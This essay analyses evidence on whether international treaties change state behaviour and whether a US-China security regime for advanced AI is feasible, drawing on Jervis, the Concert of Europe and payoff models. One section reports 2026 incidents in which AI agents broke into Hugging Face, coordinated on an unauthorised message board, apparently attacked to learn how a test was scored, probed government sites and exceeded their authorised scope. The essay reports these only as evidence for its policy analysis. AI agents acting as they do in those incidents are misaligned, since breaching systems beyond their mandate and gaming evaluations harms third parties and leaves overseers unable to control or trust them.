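The 50-point gap is far too large to be the effect of the promise, because the two groups differed before anyone signed. The IMF generally encourages a country to accept Article VIII only after the country has removed most or all of its restrictions. Von Stein found that, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. After allowing for other measured differences, she could not distinguish their behaviour in those four years from that of countries that had already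 signed.

Simmons had controlled for many economic and political differences, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. A strongly committed government is more likely to sign, and less likely to restrict payments whether or not it signs. Von Stein used a model that estimates both which countries sign and which impose restrictions, and allows the unmeasured influences on the two decisions to be correlated. She concluded that the legal promise had little effect apart from the conditions that led states to make it.

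In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that most of the difference between the estimates had nothing to do with selection. Their calculations for countries that had last restricted payments one year earlier are below.

| Model | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions | 95 per cent interval |
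|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original type of model | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with another assumed probability curve | 22 points | 17 to 27 |
| Von Stein's model, with no unmeasured selection | 16 points | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Von Stein's model, allowing for unmeasured selection | 13 points | −3.5 to 28.5 |

Allowing for unmeasured selection lowers the estimate by only about 3.5 points. Most of the remaining difference comes from how each model treats the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's model includes a variable marking the years after a country has signed, which almost completely determines the outcome that the first part of the model is supposed to predict. The model put the probability of signing above 0.999999 for 1,232 observations, and they argue that its estimates would be unreliable however much data it had.

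They then matched countries that had signed with similar countries that had not, and found an effect close to Simmons's original figure. But matching can only account for what researchers have measured, so it cannot rule out von Stein's worry that an unmeasured commitment to open markets could explain the effect.

The interval in the last row of the table includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one Simmons first reported. The data therefore do not support a confident claim either that the legal promise had no effect or that its effect was as large as Simmons thought.

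Simmons and Hopkins make a more basic objection to the choice in von Stein's title. They argue that a treaty can both screen out governments that do not intend to comply and restrain members when an unforeseen crisis tempts them to break it. A government may also remove its restrictions early to prepare for signing, in which case the treaty caused part of the fall in restrictions before signature.

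Every country in the data was already a member of the IMF, so the studies compare countries that had made different promises within one regime. They do not estimate what would have happened without the regime. A general shift towards free-market ideas might have changed policy well before countries accepted Article VIII, but so might the IMF's annual consultations and members' wish to be in good standing. The IMF could therefore have influenced policy even if the legal promise had no effect.

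In a later review of the field, Simmons wrote that almost all studies of treaties, not just those about money, face serious problems of this kind, and that the statistical remedies are highly imperfect.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like a clear success. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the optimists' case: more than 190 countries have joined, only North Korea has left, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

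States with no interest in nuclear weapons have the least reason to stay out of a treaty against them, which makes it hard to tell whether the treaty changes what states do. Suppose that 80 states have little interest in the weapons and 20 have a strong interest, and that 76 of the first group and 10 of the second join. Whether or not they join, 1 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second start a weapons programme. About 4 per cent of members would then start one, compared with 22 per cent of non-members. The treaty would seem to cut the risk by four-fifths even though it had no effect.

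South Africa shows how hard it is to tell such cases apart. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined the treaty in 1991. A researcher who dates the treaty's effect from membership would conclude that it played no part in the decision to disarm. But if the government disarmed partly because it wanted the international acceptance that came with joining, the treaty influenced the decision before South Africa joined.

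Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' records on other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to accept treaty commitments. After accounting for this, they still found that states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Their method reasonably answers one version of the objection, that some governments simply like joining treaties. It is worse at detecting a specific interest in nuclear weapons. A government might sign nearly every treaty on trade, pollution and human rights and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour.

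Other researchers have reached different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes Fuhrmann and Lupu's table of 13 quantitative studies, whose findings vary, and asks whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect at all. There is good reason to doubt it, because so few states seek nuclear weapons that a handful of cases can decide the result. Nearly every state is also now a member, which leaves few non-members for comparison, and the main ones, India, Pakistan and Israel, stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons.

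Comparing members with non-members can also understate the treaty's effect. Its conditions on nuclear sales to non-members make a weapons programme harder for them too, which narrows the gap between the two groups.

Membership does not always stop a state from seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued them while they were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On balance the evidence favours some restraining effect, but much of that evidence depends on how well researchers can estimate a government's private ambitions. Haggard and Simmons advise tracing decisions inside governments. Records of what officials considered and rejected can supply evidence that is missing from a comparison of members and non-members.

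### Effects across many treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman writes at Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years and that the team searched 11 databases and examined 24,096 records. They found 224 relevant studies, of which 82 were good enough to combine statistically. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says they analysed 53 treaties.

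Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. The team found no significant overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some studies associated a treaty with harm. For example, child labour appeared to rise after states joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them.

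Outside trade and finance, treaties did better when they provided for enforcement, meaning a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

The result on oversight is consistent with the argument for quick detection, which assumes that retaliation will follow. A treaty that exposes cheats without any retaliation would probably not deter many of them. Negotiators are also likely to demand the most oversight where they think cheating is most tempting, so closely monitored treaties could have worse records because they deal with harder problems.

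Selection could also explain some of the benefit of enforcement. Governments that expect to comply have less to fear from penalties, so they are more willing to accept them. The team's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, did at least include plans to compare treaties by field and by enforcement, which makes it less likely that the team searched the data for a striking pattern afterwards. But the protocol listed "naming and shaming" as a means of enforcement, while the results count only formal penalties as enforcement.

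The studies also found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and his colleagues take this as a sign that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour, through public attention and contact between officials. In the IMF data, however, countries cut their restrictions before signing, had the fewest in the year they signed and restored some about two years later. A study that measured conduct near signature would have found a large effect even if countries had signed because their conduct had already improved.

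A treaty may have an effect even when studies find no significant one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties may have had too little rigorous study. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues examined 16,649 statistical tests in political science and found that the median test had only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting the effect implied by its literature as a whole. Combining studies makes effects easier to detect, but it helps less when the studies concern different treaties and outcomes.

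To compare results as different as trade flows and child mortality, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If two studies both find that a treaty cut pollution by 2 per cent, with standard errors of 1 and 0.5, their Z-statistics are 2 and 4. The second study provides stronger evidence of an effect, but the estimated effect is the same size. An average of Z-statistics is therefore a better guide to whether researchers have detected effects than to how large the effects were.

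Poirier and Hoffman sensibly recommend caution about any new treaty outside trade and finance that lacks enforcement. But their further claim that such treaties are unlikely to be worth the effort goes beyond the evidence. The 53 treaties are the ones researchers happened to study, and an average across them is weak evidence about an unusually well-designed agreement.

### A score for effectiveness

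Instead of asking only whether a regime had a detectable effect, Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, asked how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Their score is

(actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime).

"Actual" is what states did, "no-regime" is what they would have done without the regime, and "optimum" is the best result for all of them together. A regime scores 0 if it changes nothing, 1 if it achieves the optimum, and below 0 if it makes matters worse.

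Suppose several countries emit 60 units of a pollutant under a treaty. They would have emitted 100 without it, and 20 would have been best for them as a group. The score is (60 − 100)/(20 − 100), or 0.5, so the treaty achieved half of the ideal reduction.

Anyone can measure the 60 units of actual emissions, but the 100 is a judgement about what emissions would have been without the regime. If that judgement changes while actual emissions and the optimum stay the same, the score changes as follows.

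| Assumed emissions without the treaty | Score |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.69 |

A supporter who expected pollution to keep growing without the treaty could score it much higher than a critic who expected new technology to reduce pollution anyway. The optimum is also uncertain, because it depends on how people value health, income and future generations, but whether the treaty gets any credit at all depends on the no-regime figure. The formula does not solve the selection problem, but analysts who use it must state their no-regime assumption as a number, which others can dispute.

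Helm and Sprinz applied the score to European agreements on sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which drift across borders and cause acid rain. They found that the agreements had reduced pollution but fallen well short of the optimum. Counting compliance alone would have shown neither the improvement over having no regime nor the remaining gap to the optimum.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest example of an effective regime outside trade and finance. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to end use of these CFCs by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

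The world has since phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

These results make the effectiveness score depend unusually little on what would have happened without the protocol. On a scale where the original level of use is 100 and the optimum is 0, the present level is 2. The score is 0.98 if use would have stayed at 100 without the protocol, 0.95 if it would have fallen to 40, and 0.80 if it would have fallen to 10. A sceptic could deny the protocol most of the credit only by arguing that governments would have almost eliminated these chemicals without it.

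That argument has some force for the United States, which had banned most uses of CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that making the protocol's cuts would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country did the same. A government that accepted those figures had ample reason to act alone. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that other countries' early reductions were also consistent with what each would have chosen on its own.

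This explanation fits the later, near-complete phase-out less well, especially in poorer countries that had more urgent uses for their money. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China and India joined only after that agreement. Their timing suggests that the regime's terms affected their choice, though the growing supply of substitutes also made it cheaper to join.

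A serious breach later tested the protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to help trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government did not dispute the ban and acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists took about six years to discover the breach, but they could do so from outside the country because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

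### What carries over to strategic rivals

Together these studies make it hard to defend the strongest sceptical view, that regimes have no independent influence. If that were true, the Montreal Protocol's results and the consistent effects of trade agreements would be very difficult to explain. The average effect in other areas is less certain. Most of the evidence also concerns problems where complying did not expose a state to military danger. A country that leaves international payments unrestricted or gives up CFCs does not usually worry that a neighbour will cheat and use the advantage to attack it.

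The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers a strategic technology, but it mainly prevents other states from acquiring the nuclear weapons that five recognised powers already have. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent the spread of these weapons even while they raced to build more themselves. The treaty is therefore better evidence that leading powers can jointly restrain other states than that they can restrain each other.

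Hoffman and colleagues' result on security treaties is closer to the subject but still limited, because they excluded bilateral agreements. Many of the agreements that limited Washington's and Moscow's forces were bilateral.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from each country working in the other. But over the same years the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system.

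The same government kept one commitment while breaking the other, so hostile political goals alone cannot explain this difference. Inspection is probably part of the explanation. Reciprocity probably is too, because the missile treaty also removed American missiles that threatened Soviet territory, whereas the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had no stockpile left to trade.

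Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, as its terms provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Strange would point out that Russia's interests had changed, since its neighbours were building the kind of missiles it had given up. But those neighbours had never been bound by the treaty, and Russia's suspected tests began only after the inspectors had left. The case fits her view that changing interests undermine regimes, but also the view that inspections had helped keep those interests in check.

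## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions for a security regime

Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors watch them destroy missiles while they were still rivals, so hostility alone does not rule out a regime. The United States and China would still need a reason to want one for advanced AI. Hasenclever and colleagues group theories of why regimes form into three families, based mainly on power, interests or knowledge.

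| | Power | Interests | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Realism | Neoliberalism | Cognitivism |
| What moves states | Their own gains, and how these compare with others' gains | Their own gains | Their beliefs about the world and their role in it |
| What a regime depends on | The distribution of power, which also affects who benefits most | Interests that states share but cannot realise separately | Ideas that shape what governments take their interests to be |
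| Influence credited to regimes | Weak | Medium | Strong |

On the power account, a regime for AI would have to suit the United States. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, points out that American companies build most frontier models and that the US government controls much of the supply of compute, the processing power used to train and run them. On the interest account, a regime would depend on what each side would gain or lose by holding back. But nobody has seen how a race to build more advanced AI ends, so states can only forecast those gains and losses, and knowledge matters more for AI than it did for tariffs.

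Hasenclever and colleagues also call a regime effective if its members follow its rules and it serves its purpose, and robust if it survives a change in power or interests. The technical balance in AI can shift within months, so a regime could be effective for a year and then fail at the first major shift.

### Jervis's conditions and the Concert of Europe

Jervis thought regimes were harder to build for security than for trade because security is more competitive, a mistake can be fatal, and governments find it difficult to tell how much security they have or need. In the 1982 issue of *International Organization*, he set out four conditions for a security regime. As an example that met them, he gave the Concert of Europe, the system the great powers used to manage their relations after Napoleon's defeat.

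| Condition | Europe after 1815 | Equivalent for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The great powers want a more regulated environment | The victors had written the peace and were fairly satisfied with it | Both governments prefer mutual restraint to an open race |
| Each believes that the others want it too | The powers met often and communicated frankly | Each thinks the other would hold back |
| None believes that expansion is the best route to safety | The powers expected the Concert to protect them | Neither thinks its safety lies in getting ahead |
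| All see war and the unregulated pursuit of security as costly | They remembered a long war and feared revolution | Both expect an open race to do serious damage |

Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, writes that the Concert lasted from 1815 to 1854 and was strongest before 1822. Its members "did not play the game as hard as they could" and passed up chances to exploit one another's temporary weakness. They agreed to settle major issues together and often negotiated jointly with outsiders such as Turkey, partly so that each could see the others were not making private gains. When Britain, France and Russia acted together to win independence for Greece, their treaty ruled out new territory, exclusive influence or special commercial advantages for themselves.

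Britain was never fully convinced. Its foreign secretary, George Canning, called conferences "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not". But the powers mostly stopped encouraging revolutions in one another's countries, because they believed unrest would spread. A state that badly humiliated a rival might cause a revolt there and then face one at home.

These restraints differ from those of a balance of power, in which a state holds back only because others block it. In 1982, Jervis did not consider relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a regime, because they rested on each side's own power and interests, as the limits in the Korean War had. Each superpower could protect its core interests with its own nuclear weapons, while the powers of 1815, except perhaps Britain, could not make themselves safe alone.

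Jervis found only three concerts in modern history, and two of them lasted about a year. All three followed a major war against a state that had tried to dominate the others. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that if a concert must by definition follow such a war, nobody could build one to prevent it. The objection is weaker against Jervis's explanation than against his definition. He thought the wars mattered because they made conflict look more damaging, cooperation more valuable and exploitation less tempting. In principle, something other than a war could have the same effects.

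### Whether both governments want restraint

President Trump has publicly refused to slow AI development. In September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. That month he signed an accord with six technology companies under which they accept internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and does not commit the government to hold back.

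The Chinese government's position is less clear. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, but he also called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI agents and devices through more than 70 per cent of the economy's main sectors by 2027. A government with that target is unlikely to want a general slowdown, but it could spread existing systems through the economy while limiting the development of more capable ones.

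China also restricts some AI products at home. Its rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to the *South China Morning Post*. Such rules are weak evidence for a security regime, because the Chinese government would want them whatever the United States did. A security regime requires governments to accept limits that they would reject if their rivals did not accept them too.

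Neither government, then, has shown that it wants a general limit on advanced AI, though they may want narrower ones. They agreed in September to hold talks on AI, and both have an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals. The Concert's joint dealings with Turkey and the superpowers' cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons suggest that rivals find it easier to restrain third parties than to restrain themselves.

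### Whether each believes the other would hold back

A Chinese official who took Trump's statements at face value would put the chance of American restraint close to zero. In an assurance game, that belief is enough to make China race, even if it would prefer that nobody did. Governments are sometimes willing to discuss in private what they refuse in public, but that willingness does little to reassure the other side unless the other side learns of it.

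Distrust would be a smaller problem if each government could see what the other was doing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is more likely when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If a state's weapons could only protect it, a rival would not need to fear them.

Advanced AI does badly on this test. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside either way. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that inspecting a weapon can make it less useful. A cyber weapon depends on secrecy and may be useless once a rival has seen it, whereas shells in a magazine work just as well after an inspector has counted them.

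Leicht thinks verification is also too difficult politically. Researchers have made progress on showing that it is technically possible, but governments would still have to give outsiders some access to the models and training methods that they are starting to treat as strategic secrets. A government may want to hide even the amount of compute used in training.

Accidents are another difficulty because they can look like deliberate operations. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI probed US government websites without authorisation. If they had probed Chinese ones, Beijing would have had to decide whether this was a company's mistake or an American operation. A denial from Washington would not have helped, because Washington could have issued the same denial in either case.

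The superpowers partly addressed such doubts through the Standing Consultative Commission, set up under the SALT agreements, where American and Soviet officials exchanged technical information in confidence. Jervis reports that one side sometimes stopped or changed an activity that looked like a violation, and sometimes persuaded the other that the activity was allowed. Such a body can correct misunderstandings between governments that have already agreed on limits, but it is much less useful to governments that have not.

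### Whether safety lies in getting ahead

The American government largely answered this question in its main AI policy document of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, in which Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. Jervis wrote about states that seek safety through territory, but a government that seeks it through a permanent technical lead creates the same problem, since only one state can have the lead.

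China's pursuit of self-reliance is more ambiguous. It could be an attempt to overtake the United States or a defence against a rival that can cut off its supply of chips, and the same factories would serve both purposes. The United States has repeatedly changed the terms of that supply. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, allowed sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips, in December 2025, and issued new chip rules on 16 November 2026.

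American controls on chips can substitute for mutual restraint. They slow China without requiring anything of American companies, so an American government that believes they work has less reason to bargain. Washington could also offer to relax them in return for limits on both sides. But as long as it keeps changing the terms at its own discretion, Beijing has good reason to build its own supply of chips rather than rely on such an offer.

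A freeze at the present level of development would also preserve the American advantage in chips, and China might see it as a way to make its weakness permanent. Jervis gives a similar reason for the failure of cooperation after 1945: the Soviet Union was too weak to accept arrangements that would have opened it to Western influence and left it exposed if its partners broke their word. The Concert, by contrast, worked partly because the victors liked the settlement and the terms for France were moderate.

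Jervis thinks a high level of cooperation is harder to maintain when there are only two main powers. If one member of the Concert exploited another, the victim could expect help from the rest, or at least no further harm, which Jervis calls a safety net. In AI, a state that held back while its rival raced could not count on a third country to make up the loss.

### Whether an open race looks costly

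The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that an open race could harm even the leading country. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

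Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) later reported that badly configured tests had let Anthropic's models into the systems of real organisations. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, which the Associated Press linked to the probing of government sites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

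These events show that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems and suffer real harm as a result, but not that competition between states caused the failures. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a distinction between accidents, deliberate misuse and structural risks, which arise when a new technology changes the incentives around it. A government that saw the Hugging Face attack as an accident would demand better isolation of test systems. Washington would have a reason to negotiate with Beijing only if it saw the attack as structural, because it would then ask whether the company had cut corners to stay ahead and whether companies in rival states were doing the same.

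After the attack, Trump refused to slow down, so the incidents had not by then persuaded him that the race itself was the problem. The companies also contained the damage. The powers of 1815 had seen how much harm competition can do through a generation of war, and no AI incident so far has shown this nearly as forcefully.

### What would tip the payoffs

In the assurance game derived earlier, each state gets 4 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, and 0 if it shows restraint while the other races. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if w, the payoff for racing alone, is above 4. Several beliefs about advanced AI raise or lower w.

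| Belief | Effect on w |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows into a large one | Raises it |
| A follower can copy or steal an advance within months | Lowers it |
| A lead would disable a rival's defences before it could respond | Raises it |
| Others would discover a secret effort and catch up | Lowers it |
| The developer might lose control of its own system | Lowers it |

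The belief about control can be put into the model. Suppose that racing alone would be worth 5 to a state if nothing went wrong, so that without danger the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability that a race ends in a disaster that hits both states, whether one of them races or both do, and let L be the payoff of that disaster. Mutual restraint avoids it. Racing alone is then worth

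w = 5(1 − q) + Lq,

which falls below 4 when q is greater than 1/(5 − L). Mutual racing and restraining alone lose value too, because the disaster hits a state that held back as well. The confidence that a state needs before it will hold back becomes

p ≥ 2(1 − q) / [2(1 − q) + 4 − w].

| Chance of disaster (q) | Confidence needed if disaster is as bad as being left behind (L = 0) | Confidence needed if it is much worse (L = −10) |
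|---|---|---|
| 0 | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |
| 10 per cent | No confidence is enough | 0.78 |
| 20 per cent | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 30 per cent | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 50 per cent | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The game changes once a government puts the risk above about 7 per cent if L is −10, or above 20 per cent if L is 0. Two governments can therefore agree on the risk and still be in different games if only one of them thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as a disaster for everyone.

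The table assumes that a lone racer runs the same risk as two competing ones. Many people who favour a lead disagree, arguing that a country well ahead could slow down and take care. Suppose that a lone racer faces only a 5 per cent chance of disaster, while a two-way race carries 50 per cent. With L at 0, racing alone is worth 4.75, and the game stays a prisoner's dilemma however dangerous the two-way race is. With L at −10, the game becomes chicken, because racing alone is worth 4.25 but mutual racing is worth −4, less than the −0.5 a state expects if it holds back while the other races.

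Fear of AI therefore helps a regime only if governments fear their own systems as well as their rival's. A warning that the race is dangerous can make a confident government try harder to win it quickly. The summer's incidents happened inside leading American companies, which makes it harder to argue that the leader in the race would be safe. An American official could still reply that the companies would have been more careful if no rival had been close behind.

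Chip controls reduce what China could gain by racing alone, but they also make a long American lead more plausible. That raises w for the United States and could turn its side of the game into a prisoner's dilemma, while China's side moves away from one. If the controls led China to prefer mutual restraint, the United States might no longer be willing to offer it.

### Whether experts could change what governments want

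Most officials cannot estimate probabilities such as q. Peter Haas argued in 1992 that governments facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to an epistemic community, his term for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for testing claims, and a policy they want adopted. The experts gain influence when governments appoint them to ministries and delegations, where they can change how a government understands its interests.

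Haas's main case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first saw environmental controls as an obstacle to its development, but it came to support a regional plan after marine scientists gained positions in its administration. Haas found that the countries where such experts had the most influence took the strongest measures.

Emanuel Adler wrote in the same year about a case closer to AI. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a group of American strategists, including Schelling, worked out that some weapons make war more likely even if the side that builds them wants only to defend itself. Their example was a missile shield. A superpower might be tempted to strike first if its shield could block the missiles its rival had left to retaliate with, and the rival would build more missiles to overcome the shield. Some members of the group joined the Kennedy administration, and others argued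 the case with Soviet scientists at private conferences.

The Soviet government did not accept the argument at first. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defensive weapons were moral and that offensive ones were the problem. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. In the model's terms, the strategists had lowered the payoff of getting ahead. The Soviet leaders may also have feared that the Americans would build better defences, so ideas were probably not the only cause.

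AI researchers have some of what Haas described. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, brought together experts nominated by some 30 countries, including the United States and China. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement in Shanghai calling for verifiable red lines. American and Chinese experts therefore have channels for talking to each other, as the strategists did.

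The shared belief about cause and effect is weaker. The 2025 report found that experts disagreed on the question that matters most for q, whether people could lose control of advanced systems. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be great. An official could use that report to support almost any row of the table above. The strategists of the 1960s also disagreed about much, but they could show on paper how a missile shield would change each side's choices. The incidents of 2026 may have narrowed the range of opinion on AI, since agents have now escaped their limits outside the laboratory, but a breach that a company can stop is only indirect evidence about whether a system could become impossible to stop.

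Several people inside AI companies have called for a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate worldwide. He also committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

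Executives do not fit Haas's description well, because they have money at stake. A coordinated pace could protect the leading companies from competitors behind them, and a government may discount the executives' advice for that reason. Accepting a loss is stronger evidence of sincerity than writing an essay, though sincere people may still be wrong. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV.

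Adler's strategists also held government posts. By mid-September 2026, days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump had dismissed the need for any guardrails on AI other than a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Expert opinion had changed some companies' behavior before it changed the American government's stated aims.

### Precedents and forecasts

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for historical cases in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and found no clear example. The Cold War cases fit this finding. The United States kept its nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones, and after the superpowers destroyed missiles in the 1980s, they could still reach the same targets with other missiles or aircraft. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, because its value comes from being useful for almost everything.

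They find strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, which combines limits on the spread of a technology with norms about its use, as with nuclear weapons. They doubt this would work as well for AI, because trained specialists handle enriched uranium, whereas billions of people use AI, and thieves can copy a model. But making advanced chips depends on a few suppliers, and the industry may become concentrated in a few companies, both of which would make control easier.

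The historical argument deserves limited weight because there are few cases, and analysts can usually find a substitute for a weapon after states have agreed to give it up. Limits might also apply to particular capabilities rather than to AI as a whole. A state that gave up AI control of nuclear launches, for example, would have a substitute in the officers who control them now. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

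Leicht objects that governments will not create meaningful institutions before powerful AI arrives, because they disagree about how important it will be and keep changing their minds. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on consumer markets, and it nearly failed once ChatGPT-era systems made AI a matter for heads of government. Leaders reopened compromises that officials had reached, because AI had seemed less important when the officials negotiated them. An international treaty would take longer, and governments would change their minds about AI's importance more times along the way.

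He expects agreements to come after a shock instead, and to be narrow and hurried. One example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford to build warships at the old rate and the United States had little need for more. He thinks the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran may be the most useful example. It dealt with one risk from one country, and China, Russia and the United States all supported it, although it did not last. He recommends that researchers prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis, and that they help countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar understand AI well enough to mediate.

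The months after the Hugging Face attack fit this forecast fairly well. Leaders responded with a voluntary accord and an agreement to talk, neither of which would have looked likely a year earlier. But the shock produced no binding limit, so Leicht still has to explain how large a shock would be enough. Waiting is also risky, because if AI gives one country a decisive lead, that country will have less reason to bargain than it had before. Leicht admits that agreements made in a crisis can be bad, and cites the Treaty of Versailles.

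A bleaker forecast is that strategic AI will divide the world into opposed security blocs. Dependence on suppliers could create these blocs without any formal alliance. Leicht observes that middle powers need American chips and models, and would therefore avoid a process led by China. If China became an alternative supplier, its customers would have a similar reason to avoid one led by the United States. Each bloc might then have strict rules for its own members but share none with the other bloc.

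Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects a different kind of fragmentation, between commercial AI and AI that states build for defence and intelligence. Engineers and regulators deal with commercial systems directly and can cooperate on concrete problems, while leaders think about defence and intelligence systems through abstract images of an enemy. He therefore expects shared technical standards to exist alongside an arms race but do little to calm it. He compares this to the gas trade between Russia and the European Union, which continued through years of worsening relations. European governments cut most of that trade after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so such cooperation can end when a conflict escalates. Commercial and military AI are also hard to separate, because a company may sell the same model to shops and armies.

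Others think shared danger will be enough to make states cooperate. Forsyth (2013) made this argument about cyberspace in *What Great Powers Make It*. He wrote that as the great powers come to depend on a common resource, the security of each depends on the security of the resource, so they will inevitably cooperate to protect it. He compared this to fishing states agreeing to limit the catch before the fish run out. He expected China to learn the role of a great power, as others had before it.

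The record since then is less encouraging. The UN's members endorsed voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015, but the United States and China still accuse each other of breaking into networks that their economies depend on. Many fishing states have also kept overfishing, although all of them could foresee the result.

Jervis had noticed a gap in this reasoning in 1982. Both superpowers wanted to avoid all-out war, but either could prevent one by giving way, so the other could exploit its caution. Some dangers from AI work the same way, such as a crisis in which each country threatens to hand its weapons to automated systems. But if either country could release a system that escapes its developer's control, the other could not prevent the disaster by giving way, so it would have a reason to seek limits on both.

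## How far expectations about advanced AI have converged

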